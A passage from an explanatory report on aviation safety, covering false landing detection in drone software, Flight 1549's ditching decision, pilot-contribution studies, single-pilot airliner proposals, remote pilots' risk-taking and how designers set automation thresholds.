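ATSB's *Loss of control during taxi, involving RF Designs Mephisto, remotely piloted aircraft* (2022), a report by Australia's transport accident investigators, explains why. The software started an "abort landing" manoeuvre when three conditions were true:

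1. The drone was in automatic mode.
2. It was in the landing stage of its flight plan.
3. The pilot's throttle was above 90 percent.

The manoeuvre commanded full power and a climb, and overrode the pilot's controls. That would have been reasonable for a go-around, but the pilot wanted to taxi. The software treated a drone on the ground as one that was still landing, which is the reverse of a false landing.

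The drone was now heading towards people. The pilot considered grabbing it, saw that it was moving too fast, and flicked the mode switch again. This restored control, and the pilot steered the drone into the boundary fence with only minor damage.

The pilot succeeded partly because the drone was accelerating along the ground rather than falling, and because one familiar switch could restore manual control. A colleague at the ground control station could have cut the fuel, but the pilot had no time to ask by radio.

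The pilot had missed two signs that automatic mode was still on. The flaps had not retracted, and the switch had probably clicked once instead of twice. The ATSB judged that the pilot likely missed these signs because of fatigue after a week of 12-to-14-hour days. A recent change to the switch also made the mistake more likely, because it made automatic mode harder to turn off on the ground. The switch had previously had one "on" position and two "off" positions, and the operator changed this so that nobody would accidentally disengage automatic mode in flight.

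Afterwards the operator fitted two-position switches and a guarded switch that shuts down the engine and overrides everything else. Crews now stop the engine on the runway and push the drone back by hand. The software could also check speed and block an abort when the drone is stationary. Ground contact alone should not block an abort, since a pilot may need to go around after touching down.

### Sensors that fail in different ways

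More sensors help only if they do not all fail together. At the earlier error rate of one in 1,000, a system that needs two of three independent sensors to agree will falsely detect a landing about three times in a million. But if heavy rain causes all three to give the same false reading on one landing in 10,000, the system's error rate is at least one in 10,000, more than 30 times higher.

WK006 had two laser altimeters, and the same cloud caused false readings in both. A squat switch on the main wheels would have given a different kind of evidence of whether the aircraft had landed, but Thales left it out because switches had failed on an earlier drone and Watchkeeper had to land on rough strips. The nosewheel did have a switch, which kept the laser and radar from operating on the ground. It could not have confirmed the landing before the software lowered the nose, because it closed only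 once the nosewheel was down.

Designers also have to choose which error to risk. If an Amazon drone fails to detect that it has landed, its propellers keep spinning on the pad, which is a hazard to anyone nearby. If it wrongly detects a landing at 200 feet, its motors stop and it crashes. Requiring sensors to agree before the motors stop is the better choice when people are kept clear of the pad.

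### Checking the height before acting

Checking against another height source could have prevented several of these accidents. WK006's satellite and air-pressure readings both put it hundreds of feet up while its laser altimeters reported less than a metre. The software did not compare these readings at the start of the approach. When it finally rejected the laser altimeters at 136 feet, it kept the "on ground" status that their readings had made possible. When software rejects a sensor, it should also discard anything it has inferred from that sensor.

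A second height sensor is not always a reliable check on the first. Garmin's *Incorrect Above Ground Level (AGL) Data* (2024), a service alert about a height sensor for light aircraft, warns that the sensor may read too low in moderate or heavier rain. The low reading can disarm an automatic flight protection at a higher altitude than normal. If a designer paired such a sensor with Amazon's lidar, both might read low in the same shower. Satellite or air-pressure height would be a better check because rain does not cause the same error, though neither is precise enough to detect the moment of touchdown.

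### Limiting what one signal can do

Software can also try a small, reversible action first. Suppose a drone's software detects a landing and reduces thrust by 10 percent for half a second. If the drone is on the ground, it stays put. If it is still hovering, it drops about 5 inches and reaches a downward speed of 1.6 feet per second, which its sensors can detect. The software can then restore power instead of letting the drone fall 200 feet.

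The harm a false alarm causes depends on the action it triggers. A needless pull-up by the F-16's ground-avoidance system interrupts the flight, whereas a hovering drone falls if its motors are cut. Boeing restricted how far MCAS could move the trim on the 737 MAX, which limits the harm from a false activation.

### Testing after every change

Aurora's threshold came from earlier measurements, and Amazon's lidar became less reliable after an update, so in both cases past flights were a poor guide to the next one. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* describes the update as increasing the sensors' sensitivity. Test landings in dry weather could have missed the update's effect in rain, no matter how many were flown.

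After changing the software, engineers can run it on recorded sensor data from rain, dust, cloud and strong vibration to check whether it ever detects a landing while the aircraft is still flying. They should also feed in false readings, because recordings contain only failures that have already happened. They can then fly one aircraft with the new software before updating the others.

Watchkeeper shows why fixing one trigger is not enough. The Army resumed flying in March 2015, five months after turbulence set off the false touchdown on WK031. Less than eight months later, cloud and a routine nose-down manoeuvre set off another on WK006. The Defence Safety Authority recommended changing the software so that it could not register a landing or start post-landing actions in the air. Garwood warned that, until then, the flawed logic carried an "undefined safety risk" unless someone could show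 that no other conditions would trigger it.

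## What can human judgement add in an emergency?

Human judgement adds most when an emergency falls outside the designers' rules and the crew has at least a minute or two to think. The crew of US Airways flight 1549 had three and a half minutes, during which they decided to land on a river rather than try to reach a runway. Nobody knows how often crews save an aircraft this way, because hardly anyone counts the accidents that pilots prevent.

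### Three and a half minutes over New York

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. About two minutes later, at 2,818 feet, it hit a flock of Canada geese, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. In its accident report, the NTSB reconstructs the flight from the cockpit recording.

| Seconds after the bird strike | What happened |
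|---|---|
| 3 | The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, says that both engines are slowing. |
| 8 | He switches on the engine ignition. |
| 10 | He starts the auxiliary power unit, a backup source of electricity. |
| 12 | He takes over the controls from the first officer. |
| 22 | He tells the controller that they are turning back towards LaGuardia. |
| 60 | He turns down a LaGuardia runway and says they may end up in the Hudson River. |
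| 95 | He asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. |
| 137 | He tells the controller that they will be in the Hudson. |
| 212 | The recording ends as the aircraft reaches the water. |

The captain's response time was about eight seconds, but deciding where to land took more than two minutes.

LaGuardia was about 4.5 miles behind the aircraft and Teterboro about 9.5 miles away. To land at either, Sullenberger had to reach the runway, line up with it, touch down gently enough to keep the landing gear intact and stop before the runway ended. He called a return to LaGuardia "an irrevocable choice", because after turning back he would have had nowhere else to land if he ran out of height. The way back also crossed Manhattan, so a mistake could have killed people on the ground. He was confident that he could land on the river, which was long, wide and smooth enough. He accepted that ditching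 would almost certainly wreck the aircraft, because trying to reach a runway risked a much worse loss.

Everyone survived, five of them with serious injuries. The aircraft hit the water hard, at 125 knots on a path 3.4 degrees below the horizontal. It was descending at about 12.5 feet per second, and the impact damaged the rear fuselage. Airbus had certified the A320 for ditching at a much shallower angle, about half a degree. In 11 of 12 simulated ditchings, pilots came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, so the captain did about as well as others could. Luck also helped, because the aircraft carried rafts that this flight did not require and rescuers were close by.

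### Could the aircraft have returned to LaGuardia?

In April 2009, the NTSB and its partners tested the alternatives in an Airbus simulator in Toulouse. Pilots made 20 attempts to reach a runway, starting just before the engines failed. The investigators discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. In the other 15, the results of turning immediately were:

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
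|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

One pilot also tried and failed to reach runway 13 after a 35-second delay, which allowed for the time a real crew needs to recognise the failure and choose a plan.

One failure is weak evidence, since two of the seven immediate attempts at the same runway also failed, but a rough calculation also suggests that a 35-second delay matters. According to the airline's checklist, an A320 without engines glides about 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height and descends about 1,600 feet per minute. In 35 seconds it loses about 930 feet, enough height to glide 2.3 miles. If it keeps flying away from the airport at 200 knots during that time, the return is also about 2 miles longer.

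MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that the captain could have flown back safely. Airbus agreed that a return was "technically feasible" but said the pilots had made the right decision.

The immediate turn seems possible in hindsight because people now know things that Captain Sullenberger had to find out. The investigators had briefed the simulator pilots fully on the manoeuvre, but Sullenberger did not know whether the engines would recover. Both were still burning fuel, and more than a minute after the bird strike he thought the left one was "coming back up a little bit". The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too damaged for a restart to help. CBS News pointed out that Sullenberger also could not have known that a return would succeed.

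Focusing on the eight successes also obscures the seven failures. If every failed return had killed everyone on board, an immediate turn would have killed about 72 people on average, not counting anyone on the ground. Landing on the river was the better choice unless the captain expected it to kill almost half the people on board.

### When the checklist does not fit

Airbus had designed the crew's checklist for a different emergency, a double engine failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew has many minutes to restart the engines. The crew got through about a third of its three pages and never reached the part about ditching.

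Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit before opening the checklist, where that step came much later. The NTSB concluded that this improved the outcome because it kept the aircraft's flight-control software in its normal mode, which protects against a stall. Both the captain's improvisation and the automatic protection therefore contributed to the landing.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. In this way, a judgement that one crew had to make under pressure can become a procedure for later crews to read and programmers to put into software.

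The crew of the Qantas A380 whose engine exploded in 2010 had to improvise for longer. Their captain, Richard Champion de Crespigny, told Aerospace America that they entered the failures from 12 checklists into a laptop, which calculated that the aircraft could not land. With different data, it calculated that the aircraft could land with 139 metres of runway to spare. The sensors could not detect the holes in the wing, so the crew tested how the damaged aircraft handled before committing to the approach. No airline or Airbus manual described this test. Speed and stall warnings sounded during the approach, but the captain continued because the aircraft had behaved safely in the test.

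De Crespigny is sure that everyone on board would have died under automation alone. Nobody has tested this, and he made the claim while defending two-pilot crews. His flight also had five pilots in the cockpit, which makes it a favourable example of human judgement.

### Doubting a false reading

Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying steadily over the Indian Ocean in 2008 when a faulty computer produced false data. According to de Crespigny, it generated 42 incorrect stall warnings. The flight-control software pushed the nose down, injuring more than a hundred people. The crew countered the nose-down commands and landed the aircraft.

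Lowering the nose is the right response to a real stall, so the software's action made sense if its data were correct. But the pilots had other evidence to judge it by. An aircraft in steady cruise is unlikely to stall suddenly, and a dive that follows a stall warning is suspicious if nothing else suggests that the wings are losing lift. Even so, pilots can only counter a command like this after it has begun to move the aircraft, which was too late to protect many of the passengers.

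Doubting a machine can also be a mistake. At Überlingen, the collision-avoidance system gave the correct instruction, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead. The A380 crew had a better reason to distrust the warnings they received, because they had tested the aircraft themselves.

### Taking one pilot away

NASA and the FAA tried to measure what crews contribute by removing one of the pilots. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, describe an experiment with 36 airline pilots, who formed 18 crews. They flew a moving Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque under three arrangements:

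- Both pilots were in the cockpit throughout.
- One pilot was resting when the failure happened and returned two minutes after the alert.
- One pilot flew the whole way alone.

Of the six failures in the experiment, two gave no alert at first, two gave an alert and left an autopilot available, and two gave an alert but left no autopilot. The paper gives results for a leak in one of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems, which could disconnect the autopilot in use but left a second one available. Six crews or single pilots faced this leak under each arrangement.

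Crews took an average of 0.9 minutes to start the correct checklist with both pilots present, and 2.9 and 3.4 minutes under the other two arrangements. The time they then took to complete it did not differ significantly. A pilot flying alone therefore lost time mainly at the beginning, when he had to fly by hand, talk to the controller and find the right page.

Two of the six lone pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One selected the wrong autopilot mode, and the aircraft descended almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. The other left the aircraft on its trimmed path while he worked through the checklists, and it descended 12,000 feet in almost ten minutes before he engaged the second autopilot. The lone pilots typically rated the flight's safety as unacceptable.

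A returning pilot did not always solve the problem. One captain came back from his rest, assumed that the first officer had completed the early steps and skipped two of them. One of the skipped steps was to switch off the hydraulic pumps, which could have overheated and started a fire.

All 18 flights landed safely at Albuquerque. Kramer and colleagues concluded that flying with fewer than two pilots would require a major redesign of the automation. Their results support this for the 737's cockpit, which Boeing designed for two people. But six flights per arrangement is a small sample, and the two-minute absence explains most of the delay for crews with a resting pilot. Crews also had a checklist for the leak, so it tested workload and cross-checking more than the judgement that flight 1549 required. The experiment measured the value of a second pilot, but not the value of having any pilot,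 because no flight used automation alone.

### The rescues nobody counts

Kramer and colleagues cite research that identifies the crew as a cause in more than 60 percent of fatal accidents involving large airliners. They add that there are few or no figures on how many accidents crews prevent. This is selection bias, because investigators study flights that ended badly and therefore see most of the serious human errors but few of the rescues.

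Suppose an airline fleet has 10 accidents in a decade, six of them due to crew error, while its crews also prevent 1,000 failures from ending in a crash. Replacing the crews with software would prevent the six accidents, but the software would have to handle more than 99.4 percent of the 1,000 failures successfully to reduce the total number of accidents. The real number of rescues could be much higher or lower. Airlines collect confidential safety reports suggesting that crews deal with routine failures every day, but they cannot release the data.

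The Lion Air crew who disabled MCAS and landed safely would probably have received little attention if the same aircraft had not crashed on its next flight.

Counts of automatic saves have a similar bias, but in favour of the machine. When the F-16's ground-avoidance system pulls the aircraft out of a dive, the event is dramatic and easy for the air force and the manufacturer to count. The count of 13 pilots saved leaves out any times the system failed to act, as well as faults that pilots corrected before they caused harm.

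Automation has uncounted successes too. An autopilot makes thousands of small corrections on a flight, and some of them may prevent an emergency. A fair comparison of crews and software would examine what each did in every failure or dangerous situation, including those that ended well. De Crespigny similarly argues for studying why flights go right as well as why they go wrong, an approach safety specialists call Safety-II.

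### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

Regulators now face the practical question of what a second pilot adds. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 to let one pilot fly the cruise while the other rests outside the cockpit. EASA calls this "extended minimum-crew operations". Both pilots would still be at the controls for takeoff and landing.

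EASA's conclusion that airlines cannot yet show this to be as safe as flying with two pilots rests on research it commissioned. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a survey, earlier studies and two simulator experiments, and found several gaps:

- **Illness:** In one simulation study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Cameras, heart monitors and other sensors are not yet as accurate as a person, especially when the signs are subtle.
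- **Waking up:** Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, much longer than most emergencies allow.
- **Cross-checking:** During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport. The crew corrected the error after the second pilot returned.
- **Toilet breaks:** The pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, while healthy people go a little over two hours between breaks on average.

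These findings do not show that the arrangement is dangerous. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting, and grogginess had no measurable effect on the pilots who had just woken. However, the sample was small, and crews said it was hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. The researchers also could not judge how well some of the manufacturers' planned systems would work, because the manufacturers had not given them the details.

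Another possibility is to put the second pilot on the ground. Martins, Lieb and colleagues, in *Evaluation of operating procedures for single pilot incapacitation*, had five airline pilots take over a simulated airliner remotely after its only pilot fell ill. The pilots found the procedures workable. They could select a heading, altitude or speed but could not fly by hand, partly because a satellite link could add about 1.7 seconds to each signal's round trip. Three of the five were uneasy about handling the emergency without a second pilot to share their view of the situation. The simulation assumed good weather, a reliable link and automatic systems that could detect the illness and land the aircraft, so it did not test whether the procedures would work without these conditions.

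### The argument in 2026

Airbus has argued that new technology would let crews organise their cockpit time better during the cruise. David Semanchik, a lawyer for the US pilots' union ALPA, says the company also presents single-pilot cruise as a remedy for fatigue. He responds in Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, that other countries should adopt better rest rules. Both sides have interests beyond safety, since airlines would save money and pilots would lose jobs. A rested pilot may well perform better later in the flight, but Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether single-pilot cruise would reduce fatigue.

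After the 2025 report, EASA said it would concentrate on "smart cockpit" technology that supports two pilots, and consider smaller crews only if this technology is shown to improve safety. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030. None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) concerns reduced crews.

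The proposal has not been dropped. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign against it, bringing in cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers, according to the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

The FAA also tightened its rules for some small jets in September 2026. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that the agency will stop letting one pilot fly certain Citation models designed for two. The FAA found that, with one pilot, these jets had about twice the accident rate of other Citations flown by one pilot. This comparison does not show how much safer a second pilot makes the same aircraft. The agency also cited poor training and falsified records, which could account for some of the difference.

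### What software can already decide

Software can now do much of the job of choosing a landing site, which once seemed to require a pilot's judgement. In the emergency over Colorado in December 2025, Garmin's Autoland chose an airport, flew there and landed. Autoland can compare runways, weather and fuel without being conscious, although De Crespigny argued in 2023 that automation could not replace a pilot until computers became sentient.

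Manufacturers are extending this kind of help to larger aircraft. Skies' *The barriers to single-pilot operations* (2025) discusses Honeywell's Anthem flight deck and Airbus's DragonFly demonstrator alongside Autoland. In September 2026, developers demonstrated AI systems for cockpit decision-making at an EASA event in Cologne, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. These demonstrations do not show how well the systems would handle an emergency their developers had not planned for.

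On Flight 1549, such software could have begun the turn to LaGuardia long before the captain had finished assessing the failure, because a computer can work out in under a second which runways are within gliding distance. But it would first have had to determine that the engines would not recover, and the NTSB found that no commercial engine could diagnose its own damage in that way. Software that considered only airports would also have excluded the river as a landing site. If the software had instead displayed the runways still within reach, the captain would have had that information and could still have chosen the Hudson.

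## How does willingness to take risks affect the outcome?

Willingness to take risks matters most when an operator has time to choose. Airline pilots land from about 97 percent of unstable approaches, and they typically have most of a minute left when they decide to continue. There is only weak evidence that remote pilots take more risks because they cannot be hurt, though many people suspect it. Automated control also involves some risk, and its designers decide in advance how much to allow.

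### Slow to act, or willing to wait?

Suppose two pilots each let an aircraft sink too fast for four seconds before correcting. One has not noticed the descent rate, while the other has noticed it but expects it to return to normal on its own. The flight recorder will show the same four-second delay for both, but a better alarm would help only the first pilot.

A simple rule shows what the other pilot is weighing up. Let p be the chance that continuing will end in a hard landing, L the harm a hard landing would do, and G the cost of a go-around, including its own dangers. Going around is the better choice if:

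p × L > G, or p > G ÷ L

If a hard landing is 100 times as bad as a go-around, the pilot should go around whenever the chance of a hard landing is above 1 percent. A pilot may continue the approach at a higher risk because they underestimate that chance, which is a factual mistake, or because they care less about the harm a hard landing would do, which is a difference in attitude.

### Why pilots land from unstable approaches

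Plan continuation is the tendency to persist with a plan after conditions have changed. Landings are well suited to studying it because airlines define in advance when the plan has stopped working. An approach is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is well off its path, flying at the wrong speed, sinking too fast or not yet set up for landing. Most airlines' rules then require a go-around.

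When an approach is unstable, crews follow the rule to abandon it and go around only about 3 percent of the time, according to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry safety group. The figure comes from earlier industry studies, which found that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95 to 97 percent of those to a landing. In 1,000 approaches, about 40 would be unstable and one or two of those would end in a go-around. Airlines that tracked their own compliance gave similar rates off the record, except for a couple that reported close to 100 percent. Those airlines also said that their flight-data systems flag an approach only when it breaks more than one limit. Most rules require a go-around after a single breach, so some approaches that crews should have abandoned are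 not counted.

To find out why pilots continue, researchers surveyed 2,340 of them. About half had recently experienced both a go-around and a landing from an unstable approach, and the researchers chose at random which of the two each pilot should describe. These pilots' average answers, on a six-point scale where 6 is the highest, were:

| What pilots recalled | Went around | Continued |
|---|---|---|
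| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| They had anticipated a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| They were confident of flying a go-around well | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| They were tired | 2.75 | 2.92 |
| Looking back, they made the right decision | 5.74 | 3.51 |

The pilots who continued had judged the approach to be less dangerous than the pilots who went around did. The two groups did not differ in fatigue or in doubt about flying a go-around. The pilots who continued were not short of time either, since on average they made the decision at 843 feet, which leaves 50 seconds even at a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute.

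The pilots who continued rated their own experience as the strongest influence on them, followed by the competence of the crew. They rated pressure from their company very low and pressure from colleagues only a little higher. However, 56 percent of the pilots who went around remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 percent of those who landed.

Pilots were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups probably contained similar kinds of people, but their flights could still differ. Pilots who went around were more likely to remember wind shear, a poor view of the runway or a contaminated surface, so some of the difference in perceived risk was probably justified. A safe landing may also make pilots remember an approach as less dangerous. Most of these landings were uneventful. This helps to explain why plan continuation persists, since each uneventful landing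 gives the pilot another experience to rely on next time.

Blajev and Curtis estimate that decisions to go around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents, and the NASA paper *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft* repeats this figure. They multiplied 83 percent, the share of runway excursions that a go-around could have avoided, by 65 percent, the share of all accidents that happen during approach and landing. But excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, make up only 33 percent of accidents, and using that number gives 27 percent. The higher estimate holds only if go-arounds would prevent other approach and landing accidents equally often, as one analysis cited in the report suggests.

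Going around can also be dangerous. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. A pilot who continues a slightly unstable approach to a long, dry runway may therefore be making a reasonable choice, even if it breaks the rule.

### Does a remote pilot take more risks?

Joslin argues in *Remote control* that a remote pilot may accept more risk than a pilot on board, because the remote pilot does not share the aircraft's fate. In the rule above, L no longer includes the remote pilot's own life. DRONELIFE (2026) also says the "absence of shared fate" makes it more dangerous for drone operators to fixate on one part of a task.

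Joslin quotes military crews who sounded detached as their drones crashed. "Okay, I think it just fell out of the sky," one crew member said. Such remarks don't show whether the crews had taken a risk that a pilot on board would have refused.

He also cites studies in which remote pilots flew less aggressively when their control station moved with the aircraft. This is better evidence, but the result has two possible explanations. Motion may make pilots feel that they share the danger, or it may just help them sense how hard they are manoeuvring. If the second explanation is right, a clearer display might work as well as motion.

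Accident rates do not separate any effect of pilots' willingness to take risks from the effects of the aircraft's design and equipment. Hobbs's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* reports that in 2015 the U.S. Air Force lost MQ-9s at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 0.41 for its crewed aircraft. Hobbs attributes part of the gap to uncertified components, a lack of backup systems and poorly designed controls.

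A direct test would put the same pilots through the same emergency with and without danger to themselves. That would be unethical, so researchers have tested parts of the argument instead.

In *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions* (Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, 2017), 60 people made 21 decisions, at three levels of danger, during a simulated uncrewed cargo flight. Professional pilots and video-game players were the most confident in their decisions. Years of flying with their own lives at stake had evidently not made the professionals hesitant. However, being confident is different from taking risks, and no participants flew as if they were on board.

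Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others. The results varied with the type of decision, and people took fewer risks for others in medical choices, which are the closest to a flight emergency because health is at stake. In one experiment, *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, cautious people took more risk when deciding for a stranger and risk-seekers took less. If remote pilots behaved the same way, being away from the aircraft would make the risks they take more similar, rather than making all of them more reckless.

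These studies are more relevant to a remotely piloted airliner, where the pilot decides for passengers, than to an empty drone. Risking a drone to complete a mission may be sensible, even for a pilot who would never take the same risk with people on board.

Trust in automation may affect risk-taking more than distance does. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), volunteers landed a drone with and without an automated assistant. As they came to trust the assistant, they flew faster and descended more aggressively, and some described themselves as "reckless". Their average error in assisted landings grew from 8 to 11 centimetres, and four of the five failed assisted landings came in the last four attempts. Without the assistant, they improved with practice. The volunteers were equally safe in both conditions, so not sharing the drone's fate cannot explain the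 difference.

Most surveys don't measure how an operator's willingness to take risks affects the outcome. Ozyurek's *Collegiate Pilots' Willingness to Pilot an Aircraft in UAS Integrated Airspace* asked student pilots how willing they would be to share airspace with remotely piloted or fully autonomous aircraft. The type of control made no significant difference to their answers, but AVweb's *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy* reports that Ozyurek considers this inconclusive, partly because the sample was too small for some comparisons. The survey also covers only whether other pilots accept drones, not how a drone's pilot behaves.

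Some pilots take risks even when they are on board. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane* operations includes a study of 27 pilots in which the more risk-tolerant had been in hazardous events significantly more often. The review rates this study as weak, and a correlation cannot show that the pilots' attitude to risk caused the events.

### The advantages of being out of danger

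A person who is not afraid may think more clearly. The Pentagon made a version of this argument in a 2002 plan for its drones, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Do Drones Get Vertigo, Too?*. It predicted that no drone was likely to be lost because of "aircrew urgency to return to base and family". This was too optimistic, as the captain of Watchkeeper WK006 was safely on the ground in 2015 but still felt pressed to land the drone before the crew's duty period ended.

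Some indirect evidence supports the argument. In *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017) found that people facing losses gamble more for themselves than for a stranger. Most emergencies involve a choice between losses, so a pilot on board might attempt a long glide to a runway that a remote pilot would rule out. However, the experiments did not involve aircraft, and a remote pilot can still fear for their own career.

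Drone crews have a clearer advantage in being free to sacrifice the aircraft. In one MQ-9 accident, the starter-generator failed and the aircraft flew on battery power towards an alternate airfield. The U.S. Air Force reports that the battery was too low for a safe recovery by the time the local crew took control, so supervisors told them to ditch the aircraft in the mountains. On 24 November 2015, another crew deliberately crashed an MQ-9 worth $9.9 million after the same kind of failure and an error at a ground control station, according to Aerotech News. Nobody was hurt. With people on board, a crew would have had strong reasons to attempt the landing anyway.

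### Giving up on an aircraft too early

The same freedom can lead a crew to abandon an aircraft that it could have saved. On 3 September 2023, an Air National Guard crew in Ohio was flying an MQ-9 back from a mission in the Middle East when the aircraft's starter-generator failed. A second electrical source still powered the equipment needed for flight. The satellite link was running on a battery that would soon run out, but the aircraft could have flown home without the link.

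According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*, the pilot identified the failure correctly but made errors in the checklist and calculated the remaining flying time as if both electrical sources had failed. The operations supervisor told him to reset the generator, a step reserved for aircraft that crews have judged unrecoverable. They decided to crash-land at a forward base. The supervisor then ordered a climb with the landing gear down, which slowed the aircraft and made it less likely to reach the base, so they chose to ditch near a U.S. vessel.

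The pilot set the aircraft circling over the water, and the link failed. The aircraft circled for more than two hours before running out of fuel. Investigators concluded that, at any point before the battery died, the crew could have saved the aircraft by setting its emergency mission to return to the launch crew. They found that the supervisor had focused too quickly on a crash landing, before establishing what had failed.

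Ditching made the loss of the aircraft certain, though it may have looked like the cautious choice. The people in Ohio were in no danger. Any physical risk fell on those aboard the vessel, and the government lost an aircraft worth $26.1 million. A faster response would not have helped, because the crew's mistake was choosing a plan before they had finished diagnosing the problem.

### Trying to save the aircraft

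On 31 August 2025, an MQ-9 operated by a crew in South Dakota lost its engine after nearly 19 hours in the air, and two automatic restarts failed. The crew tried a manual restart almost seven minutes after the engine failure, then used some of the remaining height to try another, which their checklist did not require. The U.S. Air Force reports that a liaison officer then told them to attempt a "soft landing" to preserve the aircraft.

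The crew looked for flat desert and changed the landing site a few times to limit the damage and avoid populated areas. They lost the link below 2,000 feet, so nobody could steer the aircraft around an obstacle or a person after that. It came down near the chosen spot and its landing gear collapsed. Sensitive equipment was recovered before the wreck was demolished on site, at a loss of $23.6 million.

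The aircraft landed with its weapons on board, which endangered anyone near the landing site and the people who recovered the equipment. Nobody was injured. The crew could try to both save the aircraft and protect people because they could find flat ground away from houses. In a more crowded area, they might have had to choose rougher ground and give up on a soft landing.

The Air Force had accepted another risk before takeoff. Most types of military aircraft need a check flight after an engine replacement, but the MQ-9 does not, and this was the first flight with the new engine. A check flight might not have helped, because the engine ran normally for 18 hours and 40 minutes before a chafed wire apparently cut off its fuel. A short test would probably have ended long before then.

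### A practice emergency at Kandahar

An MQ-9 drone crashed on 20 February 2016 after its pilot decided to practise an approach with a simulated engine failure. The engine was working, and the crew was returning to Kandahar Airfield in Afghanistan. The plan was to glide towards the runway, then add power and fly low over it without landing.

The pilot set the power below the recommended level, according to Air Force Times' *Investigators* (2017). He remarked that the aircraft was slow, and later that the power was too low and then too high, but he continued the approach. The sensor operator warned that they were low. The pilot could not find the runway, although it was visible on his display. When he broke off the approach, the aircraft was 17 knots too slow and descending at 880 feet per minute. It hit the ground about 900 feet short of the runway.

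This was a case of plan continuation in which the pilot had almost nothing to gain, because he could have added power at any time and tried again. He had not agreed on a height at which to abandon the attempt, and relied largely on what investigators called his "internal clock". They listed overconfidence as a contributing factor. He had flown only twice in the previous 30 days and thought this was enough to stay proficient, but his squadron commander disagreed.

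He seems to have underestimated the danger rather than knowingly accepted it, so the crash is poor evidence for the shared-fate argument. People under the approach path bore the physical risk, but none were hurt. The government lost $12.3 million.

Too little confidence can also contribute to a crash. After an oil leak in June 2018, another MQ-9 crew deviated from the preferred procedure for an approach without engine power. The pilot slipped the aircraft sideways, which reduced its height, and lowered the flaps, which reduced its speed. It stalled and crashed just short of the runway. The U.S. Air Force named the pilot's lack of assertiveness as a substantial contributing factor.

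### The risks that designers choose

Every automatic system takes some chances, because its designers have to decide how likely or how close a danger must be before it acts. They do this by setting thresholds, margins and the software's objective. This contradicts the Pentagon's 2002 plan, which also claimed that robotic aircraft "are not programmed to take chances".

A lost-link timer sets how long a drone keeps following its last command after the radio link drops out, before it starts its preset procedure. A short setting makes the aircraft turn for home after every brief interruption, but a long one leaves it following an old command, which is dangerous if the pilot had made a temporary turn towards high ground. Hobbs suggests setting the timer to a few seconds near an airport and longer elsewhere.

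Operators can change this level of risk without changing the rest of the software. One remote pilot told Hobbs and his colleagues that he had set the timer to just under the length of the whole mission because repeated turn-backs were wasting fuel. This stopped the needless turns, but after a real loss of link, the drone might have followed its last command for hours.

The F-16's ground-avoidance system acts with less than a second left because its designers accepted a smaller safety margin in return for fewer needless recoveries. A system's objective also affects how much risk it takes. Swift, a racing drone, did not slow down to protect a lead.

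### Moving a go-around threshold

Suppose software orders a go-around if a drone is descending faster than a set limit at 100 feet. In the invented numbers below, there are 10,000 approaches, 40 of which would end in a hard landing if the software never intervened, and every go-around succeeds.

| Descent-rate limit (feet per minute) | Total go-arounds | Needless go-arounds | Hard landings |
|---|---|---|---|
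| No limit | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 900 | 150 | 120 | 10 |
| 800 | 400 | 365 | 5 |
| 700 | 1,000 | 962 | 2 |

Each step down the table prevents fewer hard landings and causes more needless go-arounds for each one it prevents. Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 900 causes nine needless go-arounds for each hard landing prevented. Lowering it from 900 to 800 causes 49, and lowering it from 800 to 700 causes 199.

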